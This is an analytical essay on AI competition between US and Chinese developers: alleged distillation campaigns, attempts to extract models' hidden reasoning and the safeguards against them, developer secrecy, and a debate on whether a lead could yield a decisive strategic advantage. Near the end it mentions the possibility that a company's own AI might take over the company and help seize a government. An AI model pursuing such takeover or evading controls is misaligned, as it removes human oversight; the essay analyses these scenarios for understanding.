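OpenAI alleged in early 2025 that DeepSeek had copied one of its models to build R1 (The Indian Express, *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had made a similar accusation in January, according to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*.

DeepSeek's reply came out with the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper in September 2025. The company told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not been trained to copy reasoning written by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3-Base, the model R1 started from, had been trained on web pages that included many answers written by those models. Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers doesn't require another model's outputs, so DeepSeek could have developed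 R1's reasoning itself. But V3-Base still got some help from OpenAI's models through its training data, whether or not DeepSeek intended it.

OpenAI later told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models and obtain outputs for distillation", as quoted by Just Security.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the Washington think tank SCSP, adds that campaign to the total.

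| Accused developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and uncontroversial answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks |

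Anthropic says it traced the first three campaigns through network addresses, request records and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If that is accurate, a distiller can start copying a new model almost as soon as it comes out.

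These counts don't measure how much any developer gained. Anthropic could see the exchanges but not which of them went into training, and the number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much they helped. The s1 model beat o1-preview on one mathematics contest after training on only 1,000 examples. Anthropic also used its findings to argue for tighter chip controls, which would hold back its competitors.

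In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusations. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens (words or parts of words) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' development.

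The advisory lists 12 American models that it says DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of them came out after R1's release in January 2025, and at least two, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but those two models would still fall outside the stated period. The list also omits o1, the model that R1 matched.

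On 30 September OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about an attempt, begun in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and later found related activity from more than 15,000 users. It said it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. OpenAI linked a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot but wasn't sure that everyone involved belonged to one group, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that the requests were "not necessarily successful".

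Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July (Business Today, *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, 2026). The burst of requests eight days later can't have helped train that version, though it could have helped train a later model.

### What the accused and the Chinese government say

In July, Moonshot denied creating Kimi K3 by distillation. That month, US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. China's internet regulator and its industry ministry didn't answer Reuters' questions.

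Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for factories, but they don't tell companies to distil American models. Reuters also reports that Chinese developers have asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its output begins.

Distillation itself is legal and common. American developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has defended it as important to open-source AI. The accusations, which no court has ruled on, are mainly that companies broke their suppliers' terms of service and used false accounts to do it.

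### Evidence from outside the accusers

Almost all the evidence comes from competitors of the accused, or from those competitors' government. SCSP, which shares their concern, describes the exchange counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

Chinese researchers have published some evidence themselves. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1-preview, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 10,750 examples built from about 5,000 of o1's answers. They warned that relying on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Reuters found the practice throughout more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents. These sources show that distillation from American models is widespread in China, but not how much it contributed to the strongest Chinese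 models.

A group including researchers from the University of Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute gave each of several open-weight models 90 questions, along with the first few words of a closed model's hidden reasoning. Kimi K3 often continued in words very similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while the continuations from a DeepSeek model and an American open-weight model didn't resemble Claude's. The researchers said their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Kimi K3 might, for example, have learned from reasoning transcripts that someone else had collected.

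Kimi K3 also has uneven abilities, which would fit a model that learned from selected outputs. AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 flaws in the code that runs programs in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored 32% and the leading American models 76%. The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards for the test, but customers use the models with those safeguards on, so a distiller would see few examples of the most dangerous hacking. Less compute or less interest in hacking at Moonshot could also explain the gap.

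The timing of China's catch-up counts against distillation as the main cause. Using Epoch AI's chart, SCSP estimates that the best Chinese model was about 26 ECI points behind the best American one in September 2023, about three behind in January 2025 and about nine behind in November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came before or around the start of the campaigns that the US agencies date from late 2024, and the gap widened while the alleged campaigns grew. Unreported earlier distillation could weaken this argument, and a wider gap in points doesn't necessarily mean a longer lag in months.

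### OpenAI's test of what hidden reasoning adds

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, reports a test of how much hacking skill a teacher model's hidden reasoning passes on to a student. Every training run started from the same pretrained student model and used the teacher's examples from programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. Some students were trained only on what a user normally sees: the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools. Others were trained on the teacher's exact reasoning.

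After this first stage, the students trained on the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI then trained the students further with reinforcement learning. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the exact-reasoning students stayed ahead only when the models could use the largest amount of compute tested. With less compute, the students trained only on summaries did better.

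The result only partly supports the idea that hiding reasoning protects a lead. A follower with enough compute for its own reinforcement learning can apparently make up for much of what the summaries leave out. But the exact reasoning still helped where the models had the most compute, the setting that matters most for a follower seeking the best possible performance. The comparison also measures what the reasoning adds to visible outputs, not how much a follower can learn from the visible outputs alone. OpenAI ran the study and has a commercial reason to find that hiding reasoning works, which makes the mixed result more believable.

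### The defences of autumn 2026

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the data harvested from Claude by about 90% to 99%, which The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports as distillers extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts. OpenAI strengthened its protections in GPT-6.2 Astra, which it presented on 17 November. In OpenAI's tests, automated attackers recovered the reasoning behind an earlier answer 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9% for reasoning in the current request.

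If distillation is the main reason followers keep up, the gap should now widen. Ending distillation would eventually add about six and a half months to China's lag if the Institute for Progress is right that distillation explains why the lag is half the 13 months China's compute would imply. But a lag can't grow by more than one month per month, so the full effect couldn't appear before late April 2027.

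Any effect of Anthropic's announcement had barely had time to show by early December. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 23 days after the announcement, so it had probably collected most of the training data before then. The model's lag on the Progress Index grew between launch and 3 December only because time had passed. The best sign of an effect is the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5.

Several things could keep the gap from widening even if distillation matters a great deal:

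- Followers can switch teachers. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) repeats anonymous claims that both companies turned to OpenAI's model after Anthropic tightened its defences. The claims are unverified. If a follower took half its data from Claude, a 90% cut there would reduce its total by only 45%, and by less if it collected more elsewhere.
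- The remaining data may be enough. A tenth of MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges is still 1.3 million, more than the 800,000 or so examples that DeepSeek used in one stage of R1's training.
- Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. If distillers became better at hiding, its figures would overstate the fall.

A later widening of the gap is hard to interpret because the US chip rule came five weeks after Anthropic's announcement and one day before OpenAI presented GPT-6.2 Astra. The rule and Anthropic's policy should slow the same companies over the same months. They also overlap, because Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips too.

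Comparing Chinese developers with one another might separate the two effects. Moonshot is among the accused and rents much of its compute abroad, so both policies should hurt it. Alibaba is also accused, but it is thought to own many Nvidia chips, so it should suffer mainly from the loss of distillation. ByteDance is thought to own many too, and the US agencies didn't name it. If Alibaba falls behind ByteDance during 2027, that would point to distillation as the cause. A delay at Moonshot alone would point to chips. The comparison could only be suggestive, because it covers just three companies and they differ in many other ways.

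## What secrecy does to the length of a lead

A developer can hide much more than its models' reasoning from its rivals. Leading developers now tell the public less about their models than they did in 2020. It is harder to show that this has lengthened their leads, because methods also reach rivals through departing staff, theft and other people's papers.

### Whether developers disclose less

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they tell the public about their main models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three editions.

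| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) concludes that transparency has fallen back almost to its 2023 level, but its averages exaggerate both the rise in 2024 and the fall in 2025. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports, in which the companies published new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 indicators. In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators, made several harder to meet, and added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney. Those four averaged about 22 points and the other nine about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the drop.

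Some companies became much more secretive between 2024 and 2025. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14. Only 30% of the companies contacted for the index agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

Much of what the index measures, such as energy use and usage policies, wouldn't help a rival. The indicators most relevant to a rival cover basic facts about the model, including its size and architecture. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on those.

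Developers can also disclose information to reviewers without disclosing it to rivals, and Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) notes that they increasingly share information privately. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, a private version of its August 2026 risk report, which METR discusses in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also let METR study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

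### Publication limits at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which quotes the original report, says the new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now.

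Besides methods, DeepMind held back work that showed Google's models doing badly and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

Withholding papers hasn't kept Google consistently in front. Gemini 3 beat its rivals in late 2025, but by August 2026 Google's models were no longer competitive with the best American ones on intelligence and coding benchmarks, according to Fortune (2026). Google might have fallen behind sooner if it had published everything, but its record shows that secrecy can't make up for a weak or late model.

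### What open-weight developers still publish

Developers of open-weight models publish more of their methods. Epoch AI describes three techniques that DeepSeek published with its V3 model. One reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text, another improves networks that use only some of their parameters for each word, and a third trains the model to predict several words ahead. Epoch AI says the techniques helped DeepSeek train the best open model of its time with a tenth of the compute Meta had used for Llama 3.

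DeepSeek still scored only 32 on the transparency index, and Alibaba scored 26. Open-weight developers can explain an architecture in detail while withholding the training data, as DeepSeek did with R1. Nobody seems to have measured what share of the methods in leading models remains public, and outsiders couldn't, because they can't count the methods that closed companies keep secret.

### Hiding the method, the model or the result

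A developer can hide how it built a model, the model itself, or the fact that it has achieved a result. Each kind of secrecy closes off different ways for rivals to catch up.

| What the developer hides | What rivals can still use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The method | The model's outputs and scores, and the knowledge that the result is possible | OpenAI's o1, 2024 |
| The model | Published scores, and the method if the developer describes it | AlphaZero, 2017 |
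| The result | Only what they find, hear from staff or steal | Any model nobody outside has heard of |

Withholding a model prevents distillation, or at least makes it harder. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access to only a few approved organisations, because the model was so good at finding security flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) called the model's benchmark gains "a striking leap", so rivals learned how good it was without being able to use it. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists two more models released only to selected users in early 2026, GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind. OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra and shelved its planned October release over safety concerns.

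Governments can restrict access too. The US blocked Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Mythos from 12 to 30 June, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. Such restrictions exist for safety or security reasons, but they also delay when followers can collect a model's answers.

Hiding the result has a larger effect, because rivals don't know whether the effort can succeed. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a method works at all. If it does, each attempt takes two months and has a 25% chance of success. After three failures, the team's estimate falls to about 4.5%, and it may reasonably give up. Yet a method that works would fail three times in a row 42% of the time. If the team knows that a rival has succeeded, it will keep trying and will need an average of four attempts, or eight months.

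DeepSeek was in a similar position when reinforcement learning failed on its small models. Cottier's guesses about GPT-3 also suggest that knowing a result is possible saves rivals more time than free training code does.

Secrecy can also obscure which lab was first. Microsoft and NVIDIA's model seemed to be the first to beat GPT-3 because DeepMind had held Gopher back.

Developers struggle to keep results secret for long. The blog post *Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that an accidental data leak revealed the model before Anthropic announced it. Press reports about OpenAI's Q* project appeared ten months before o1. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers also mentioned insiders who leak milestones, a culture of boasting, and the pressure to make money from new abilities.

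### How far ahead the in-house models are

Companies first use their best models internally for weeks or months of testing and further work, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Lags counted between releases miss this head start. If a leader finishes a model in month 0 and keeps it in-house for *H* months, and a follower finishes an equal one in month *L* and keeps it for *h* months, the releases will be

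*L* + *h* − *H*

months apart. A follower that is really six months behind, and that releases its model after one month while the leader waits three, will appear to be only four months behind. The measured lag is right if both wait equally long. Outsiders rarely know how long a Chinese developer uses a model before releasing it, so they can't make this correction with confidence.

The known cases give some idea of the size of *H*.

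| Model | Ready in-house | Status outside | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | Released March 2023 | 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Selected users from 7 April | 6 weeks |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | July 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November | Over 3 months |
| Anthropic's "Model 3" | August or September 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November | Over 1 month |

The Mythos date is from AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post written when the public had been waiting four months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the dates for the Anthropic models that METR gave numbered codenames. Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2 since METR's report, and outsiders can't tell whether it was one of those models.

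A company gains a useful lead somewhat after training ends, because it still has to adjust and test the model. Internal use alone doesn't mean a lead, since employees also use models that anyone can buy. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) therefore recommends a separate term, "unreleased models", for those that outsiders can't use, and warns that their abilities may be especially hard to assess.

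METR has made a rare measurement of AI progress that includes unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), on the company's own version of the ECI. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that on public models alone, someone could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

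When progress is nearly twice as fast as before, a three-month head start equals almost six months of progress at the old pace. The gap in ability between in-house and public models can therefore grow even if companies release models as promptly as before.

Researchers expect companies to hold more back once models can do AI research well. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models in-house and only a fifth expected a public release. One predicted that companies would keep the large model, partly to prevent distillation, and sell smaller models trained on it. Users would then get some of the large model's ability, and rivals could distil only the smaller models.

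### People who change employers

Hiring is the easiest way around secrecy. Courts in California, where most of the American developers are based, don't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Google DeepMind can use such agreements in Britain. It has reportedly paid some staff there to stay away from rivals for up to a year, which is long enough for much of what they know to become obsolete.

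In 2025 Meta spent heavily to try to return to the front of AI development. In June it paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new laboratory. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on ChatGPT and GPT-4. The laboratory released its first model in April 2026, ten months after Wang arrived, and Meta acknowledged that gaps remained in coding and long-running tasks.

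xAI shows how quickly a newcomer can reach the front. Elon Musk announced the company in July 2023 with a founding team that included former DeepMind, OpenAI and Google researchers. Its first model, Grok-1, came out that November and trailed GPT-4. In July 2025, after xAI had built a data centre with more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, its Grok 4 took first place on Artificial Analysis's index. The climb took two years.

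Both companies spent billions on compute as well as people, so neither case shows how much the hired knowledge helped by itself. The cases suggest that a rival with money can turn such knowledge into a strong model in one or two years. Meta needed most of a year even with people who already knew its competitors' methods.

### Trade-secret cases

Courts can punish someone who takes files, but they can do little about what a departing employee remembers. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023, while planning his own company in China, he had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates them. The files described how to run a data centre, know-how that papers tend to leave out, rather than how to train a better model.

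xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025, accusing him of taking confidential files about Grok after accepting a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging a wider effort to obtain its secrets by hiring its staff. A judge dismissed the first version of the suit against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI had not described any misconduct by OpenAI itself.

These cases are weak evidence of how often secrets leak. Almost three years passed between Ding's last copying and his conviction, so a theft that helped a rival in 2026 might not come to trial until the end of the decade. Companies may also prefer not to sue, because a trial can reveal more of the secret.

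### Theft

A hacker or an insider could take a model's weights, its code or notes about how it works. Weights give a rival the model's full ability at once but reveal only part of the training method. Notes can reveal a method, which the rival then has to implement. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of its technology, but did not get into the systems where the company builds its models. The public learned of this in July 2024.

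In October 2023 the heads of the domestic intelligence agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand accused China of stealing trade secrets on a huge scale, with AI among the targets. In a 2024 study of how to protect model weights, RAND researchers described 38 ways to attack them. They thought developers could not yet defend weights against the most capable state hackers and would probably need government help. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that unreleased models are especially tempting targets for foreign adversaries.

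These assessments concern what attackers could do. No leading developer is known to have caught up by using a stolen model, although many groups built on the LLaMA weights that leaked from Meta in 2023. A successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that theft hasn't already shortened some lead.

A company that keeps its best model in-house reduces the risk of distillation but not of theft. A method is harder to steal when fewer people know about it, but a company with thousands of engineers has to tell many of them something about the method to use it.

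### How much compute rediscovery needs

A small team could also find a secret method itself, if the experiments took little enough compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each innovation, the paper estimates how much compute the original experiments used and how powerful the hardware was.

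The amounts of compute were often tiny. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a machine with eight chips. A single Nvidia H100 running at full speed could do that many in about 11 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation. Some of those still needed a lot of hardware to test. ZeRO, which spreads a model's training across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

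Barnett then estimated that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or with no more than eight H100 chips. He concluded that American chip controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

His figures probably understate the compute needed for rediscovery. Each covers only the published experiments behind a successful idea, leaving out failed ideas and many later tests at larger scale. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that developers with more compute can test more ideas. If nine ideas fail for every one that works, the search takes ten times as much compute as the successful experiment. For the transformer, that would still be less than five days on one H100.

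However, excluding innovations that needed almost no training compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, Barnett expects the median innovation of this kind to need 10²⁴ operations in 2028, and the median hardware to be about 1,000 H100s. Testing ten ideas at that scale would take 10²⁵ operations, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4's whole training run. That is within reach of a company like Alibaba but not a university group.

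His list also leaves out the methods that matter most for this question. It covers only published innovations, none from inside closed companies, and excludes everything developers do after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning behind o1. It would therefore miss a method that is secret because nobody else would think of it or because it works only at enormous scale. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning worked only on larger models, which suggests that some methods used after pretraining work only above a certain scale.

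### Whether secrets leak or followers live on open research

Rivals matched GPT-4 and o1 quickly, which mostly fits the view that secrets leak within months. But some of those rivals had probably been working on similar methods already, so leaks are only one possible explanation.

The opposing view is that these rivals caught up quickly because so much was still public, and that they will slow down as less is made public. R1, for example, built on published methods. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, 12 came from outside DeepSeek, and the true outside share may be higher because developers tend to cite their own work. Followers have also been able to learn from the leaders' released models, which they can't do with a model that stays in-house.

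Open research is unlikely to stop completely. Universities publish, and so do the Chinese developers, who benefit from one another's papers. A six-month embargo at Google only delays a paper. More likely, published work will describe cheap improvements, while the most expensive discoveries stay inside a few companies. Commercial integer programming solvers have stayed ahead of open ones for years under roughly those conditions, though their developers also have more full-time staff.

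The evidence so far suggests that hiding a method extends a lead in language models by months at most if rivals know what the method achieved and can use the resulting model. Hiding the result and the model as well could extend the lead further, but almost nobody outside the companies can observe such a case until it is over.

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to compare how long rivals with equal compute take to match published methods and withheld ones. Equal compute matters because a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 11 months behind at the rates used earlier, even if it knew every method. That gap could easily hide a secrecy effect of a few months. No pair of cases so far meets this condition, not even GPT-3 and GPT-4.

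The embargo at Google DeepMind may offer a better test. When the company publishes a paper it has held for six months, researchers could check whether rivals' open-weight models, whose architecture anyone can inspect, already used the same method. If they did, Google gained little from the embargo. If rivals adopted the method only after the paper came out, Google gained about six months.

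## Whether a lead of months can become lasting

Hiding a method seems to lengthen leads in language models by months at most, but a few months could matter much more if AI speeds up progress. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a lead of months might be enough to dominate all rivals. He later found an error in the argument, and in the corrected version such a lead is much harder to keep.

### The 2019 argument

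Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that one AI project would become able to gain a decisive strategic advantage, whether or not it chose to. He was responding to people who expected AI progress to be spread across too many projects for any one to dominate. He gave this estimate while accepting Christiano's forecast that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

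His evidence came from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years, and he thought Germany in 1939 would have had roughly a 90% chance of beating the whole world of 1910. He concluded that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. If progress ran ten times as fast, a 3-year lead would give the same advantage, and at 100 times, a lead of less than four months would be enough.

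No country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution, and Kokotajlo thought leaks were the reason. Britain tried to keep its early machines from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. An AI project would need to keep its secrets for only a few years, and within one company rather than a whole economy. He expected leaks and spying to become only slightly more common, because they depend on people and institutions that wouldn't speed up 10 to 100 times.

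The leader could also keep its lead while finding fewer ideas than the rest of the world combined. Suppose other researchers publish 900 ideas a year, and the leader finds 100 more and keeps them secret. The leader gains 1,000 ideas a year and each rival gains 900, although the leader found only a tenth of its ideas itself.

The historical step of the argument is the weakest. One reader objected that the Germany of 1939, if moved back to 1910, would have run out of fuel because industry then couldn't have supplied its tanks. The reader also pointed out that the US was roughly 30 years ahead of its opponents when it invaded Afghanistan but still suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo thought Germany could have reorganised its economy in a year or two, but he wasn't sure what to conclude from Afghanistan.

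His arithmetic also has a gap. He imagined a one-year lead that shrinks to six months partway through the takeoff, and compared those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. His figures would be right only if progress were 30 to 300 times as fast.

### The error

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time. His corrected model starts from a rule that each project's progress depends on how many ideas it can use. If every project hoards its discoveries, the rule is

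d*I*/d*t* = *f*(*I*)

where *I* is the number of ideas a project has and *f* is the same for everyone. A follower that has as many ideas today as the leader had a year ago will repeat the leader's last year exactly, so it stays one year behind. This is true for any *f*, even one that makes progress explode. The idea lead still grows, like the distance between Kokotajlo's two cars on the motorway, because a year contains more and more ideas.

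Most projects also use public ideas, which reach the leader and the follower at the same time. The clock-time lead is roughly the number of ideas the leader has and the follower lacks, divided by the number the follower gains each year. The next table shows what happens when the pace rises tenfold and the leader's stock of secrets grows by 50%.

| | Before the speed-up | After the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
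| Leader's secret ideas | 100 | 150 |
| Ideas the follower gains a year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Clock-time lead | 1 year | About 8 weeks |
| Value of the lead at the old pace | 1 year of progress | 1.5 years of progress |

To stay a full year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas, ten times as many as it started with. In 2019 Kokotajlo assumed that a leader could keep a lead of up to three years through a takeoff. He later thought that keeping such a lead was almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century, at least for a project that produces only a small part of the world's progress. He told a reader that the correction led to nearly the opposite conclusion.

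A different reader suggested that leaks may not speed up as much as research does, so a leader could hoard more ideas before they leaked. Kokotajlo agreed and thought this made a decisive advantage more likely than in past accelerations, but he didn't know whether it would offset the shrinking lead in calendar time.

### Which kind of lead gives power

Kokotajlo corrected the size of the lead but kept his claim that the lead needed for a decisive advantage shrinks as progress speeds up. Another reader asked whether that ability depends on the idea lead instead of the clock-time lead, and a little algebra supports the suggestion. Let *D* be the leader's secret ideas, *v*₀ the yearly number of new ideas at the old pace, and *v* the number now. The clock-time lead is *D*/*v*. If a 30-year lead was decisive at the old pace, the lead needed now is 30*v*₀/*v*. The leader has enough when

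*D*/*v* ≥ 30*v*₀/*v*

and *v* cancels, which leaves *D* ≥ 30*v*₀. On Kokotajlo's own assumption, then, the pace of progress affects only how quickly the leader can collect 30 years' worth of old-pace ideas. In the example, that means 3,000 ideas, and the leader has 150.

How long this takes depends on the share of the world's progress that the leader makes and keeps secret. If the leader starts level with its rivals, nothing leaks, and its rivals have no secrets of their own, the time is 30 years divided by the product of that share and the speed-up.

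| Share the leader makes and keeps | Progress 10 times as fast | Progress 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 years | 3 years |
| 30% | 10 years | 1 year |

Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to gain a decisive advantage. On these figures, the guess holds if progress is at least 30 times as fast as before, because at that speed the company would gain a 30-year lead in a little over three years. It also holds at lower speeds if a smaller lead is decisive.

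Clock time matters because the leader has to act before its rivals catch up. Suppose the leader's 150 ideas include the design of a new weapon, and each side needs a year to build it. The leader will have the weapon eight weeks before its rival, and must use its advantage within that time. Eight weeks could be plenty for an attack on computer networks, but it is very little for a war. The US had the atomic bomb to itself for four years without dominating the Soviet Union.

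A decisive lead therefore probably has to be large enough in ideas and last long enough in clock time. Faster progress makes it easier to get far enough ahead in ideas but harder to stay ahead for long enough, except where AI also speeds up factories, armies and governments. Kokotajlo called his model "a bit janky" and said he would like to see data on whether the lead needed for domination had fallen as the yearly number of ideas rose.

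### States and companies

Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull ahead and eventually "win a war handily", and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He doubted that a company could do the same.

His main reason was trade. A company that refuses to sell its inventions earns less, so it can buy fewer chips and less of the technology that other companies sell to one another. Over time it should fall behind rivals that sell theirs. If a company had more compute than everyone else combined, it would account for so much of the world's spending that it would look more like a coalition of states than a single project.

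Kokotajlo answered that investors or a rich parent company can pay a project's bills for several years, as Google's parent did for DeepMind. Someone else suggested that a company could sell AI services without revealing how they work, as Google does with its search engine. OpenAI and Anthropic now do roughly that, so they can earn income while keeping their methods secret. But selling access still gives something away, because rivals can train on the outputs.

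Starting size also matters. One critic noted that Kokotajlo's 30-year figure comes from countries that were already among the largest in the world. A project's budget of $1 billion a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy, and it would have to double nearly 17 times to equal it. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with an even smaller fraction of the country's people and wealth and ruled it three years later.

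AI companies are much larger now than at the time of that exchange. OpenAI's revenue run rate of more than $40 billion in August 2026 was about 1/3,000 of world output, so it would have to double between 11 and 12 times to equal world output. But Kokotajlo thought a company might take over the US government through AI-assisted lobbying and some dirty tricks, not by outgrowing the world or fighting the government. He thought the company's own AI might have taken over the company first.

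### What could make a lead grow

A lead in time stays constant only if both sides progress at the same rate, and a leader with more compute progresses faster. Suppose a leader has 200 ideas, a follower has 100, and both keep everything secret. The follower's ideas double every year, and the leader's extra compute makes its ideas double 1.5 times as fast. After a year the leader has about 566 ideas and the follower has 200. The follower would now need a year and a half to reach the leader's current total, up from one year at the start.

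In their 2019 exchange, Christiano thought that compute, energy, data and other software drove most AI progress. Kokotajlo gave more weight to a few talented people talking to one another. If Christiano was right, leads in compute matter more and secrets less, and the best-funded project could pull ahead even if it published everything.

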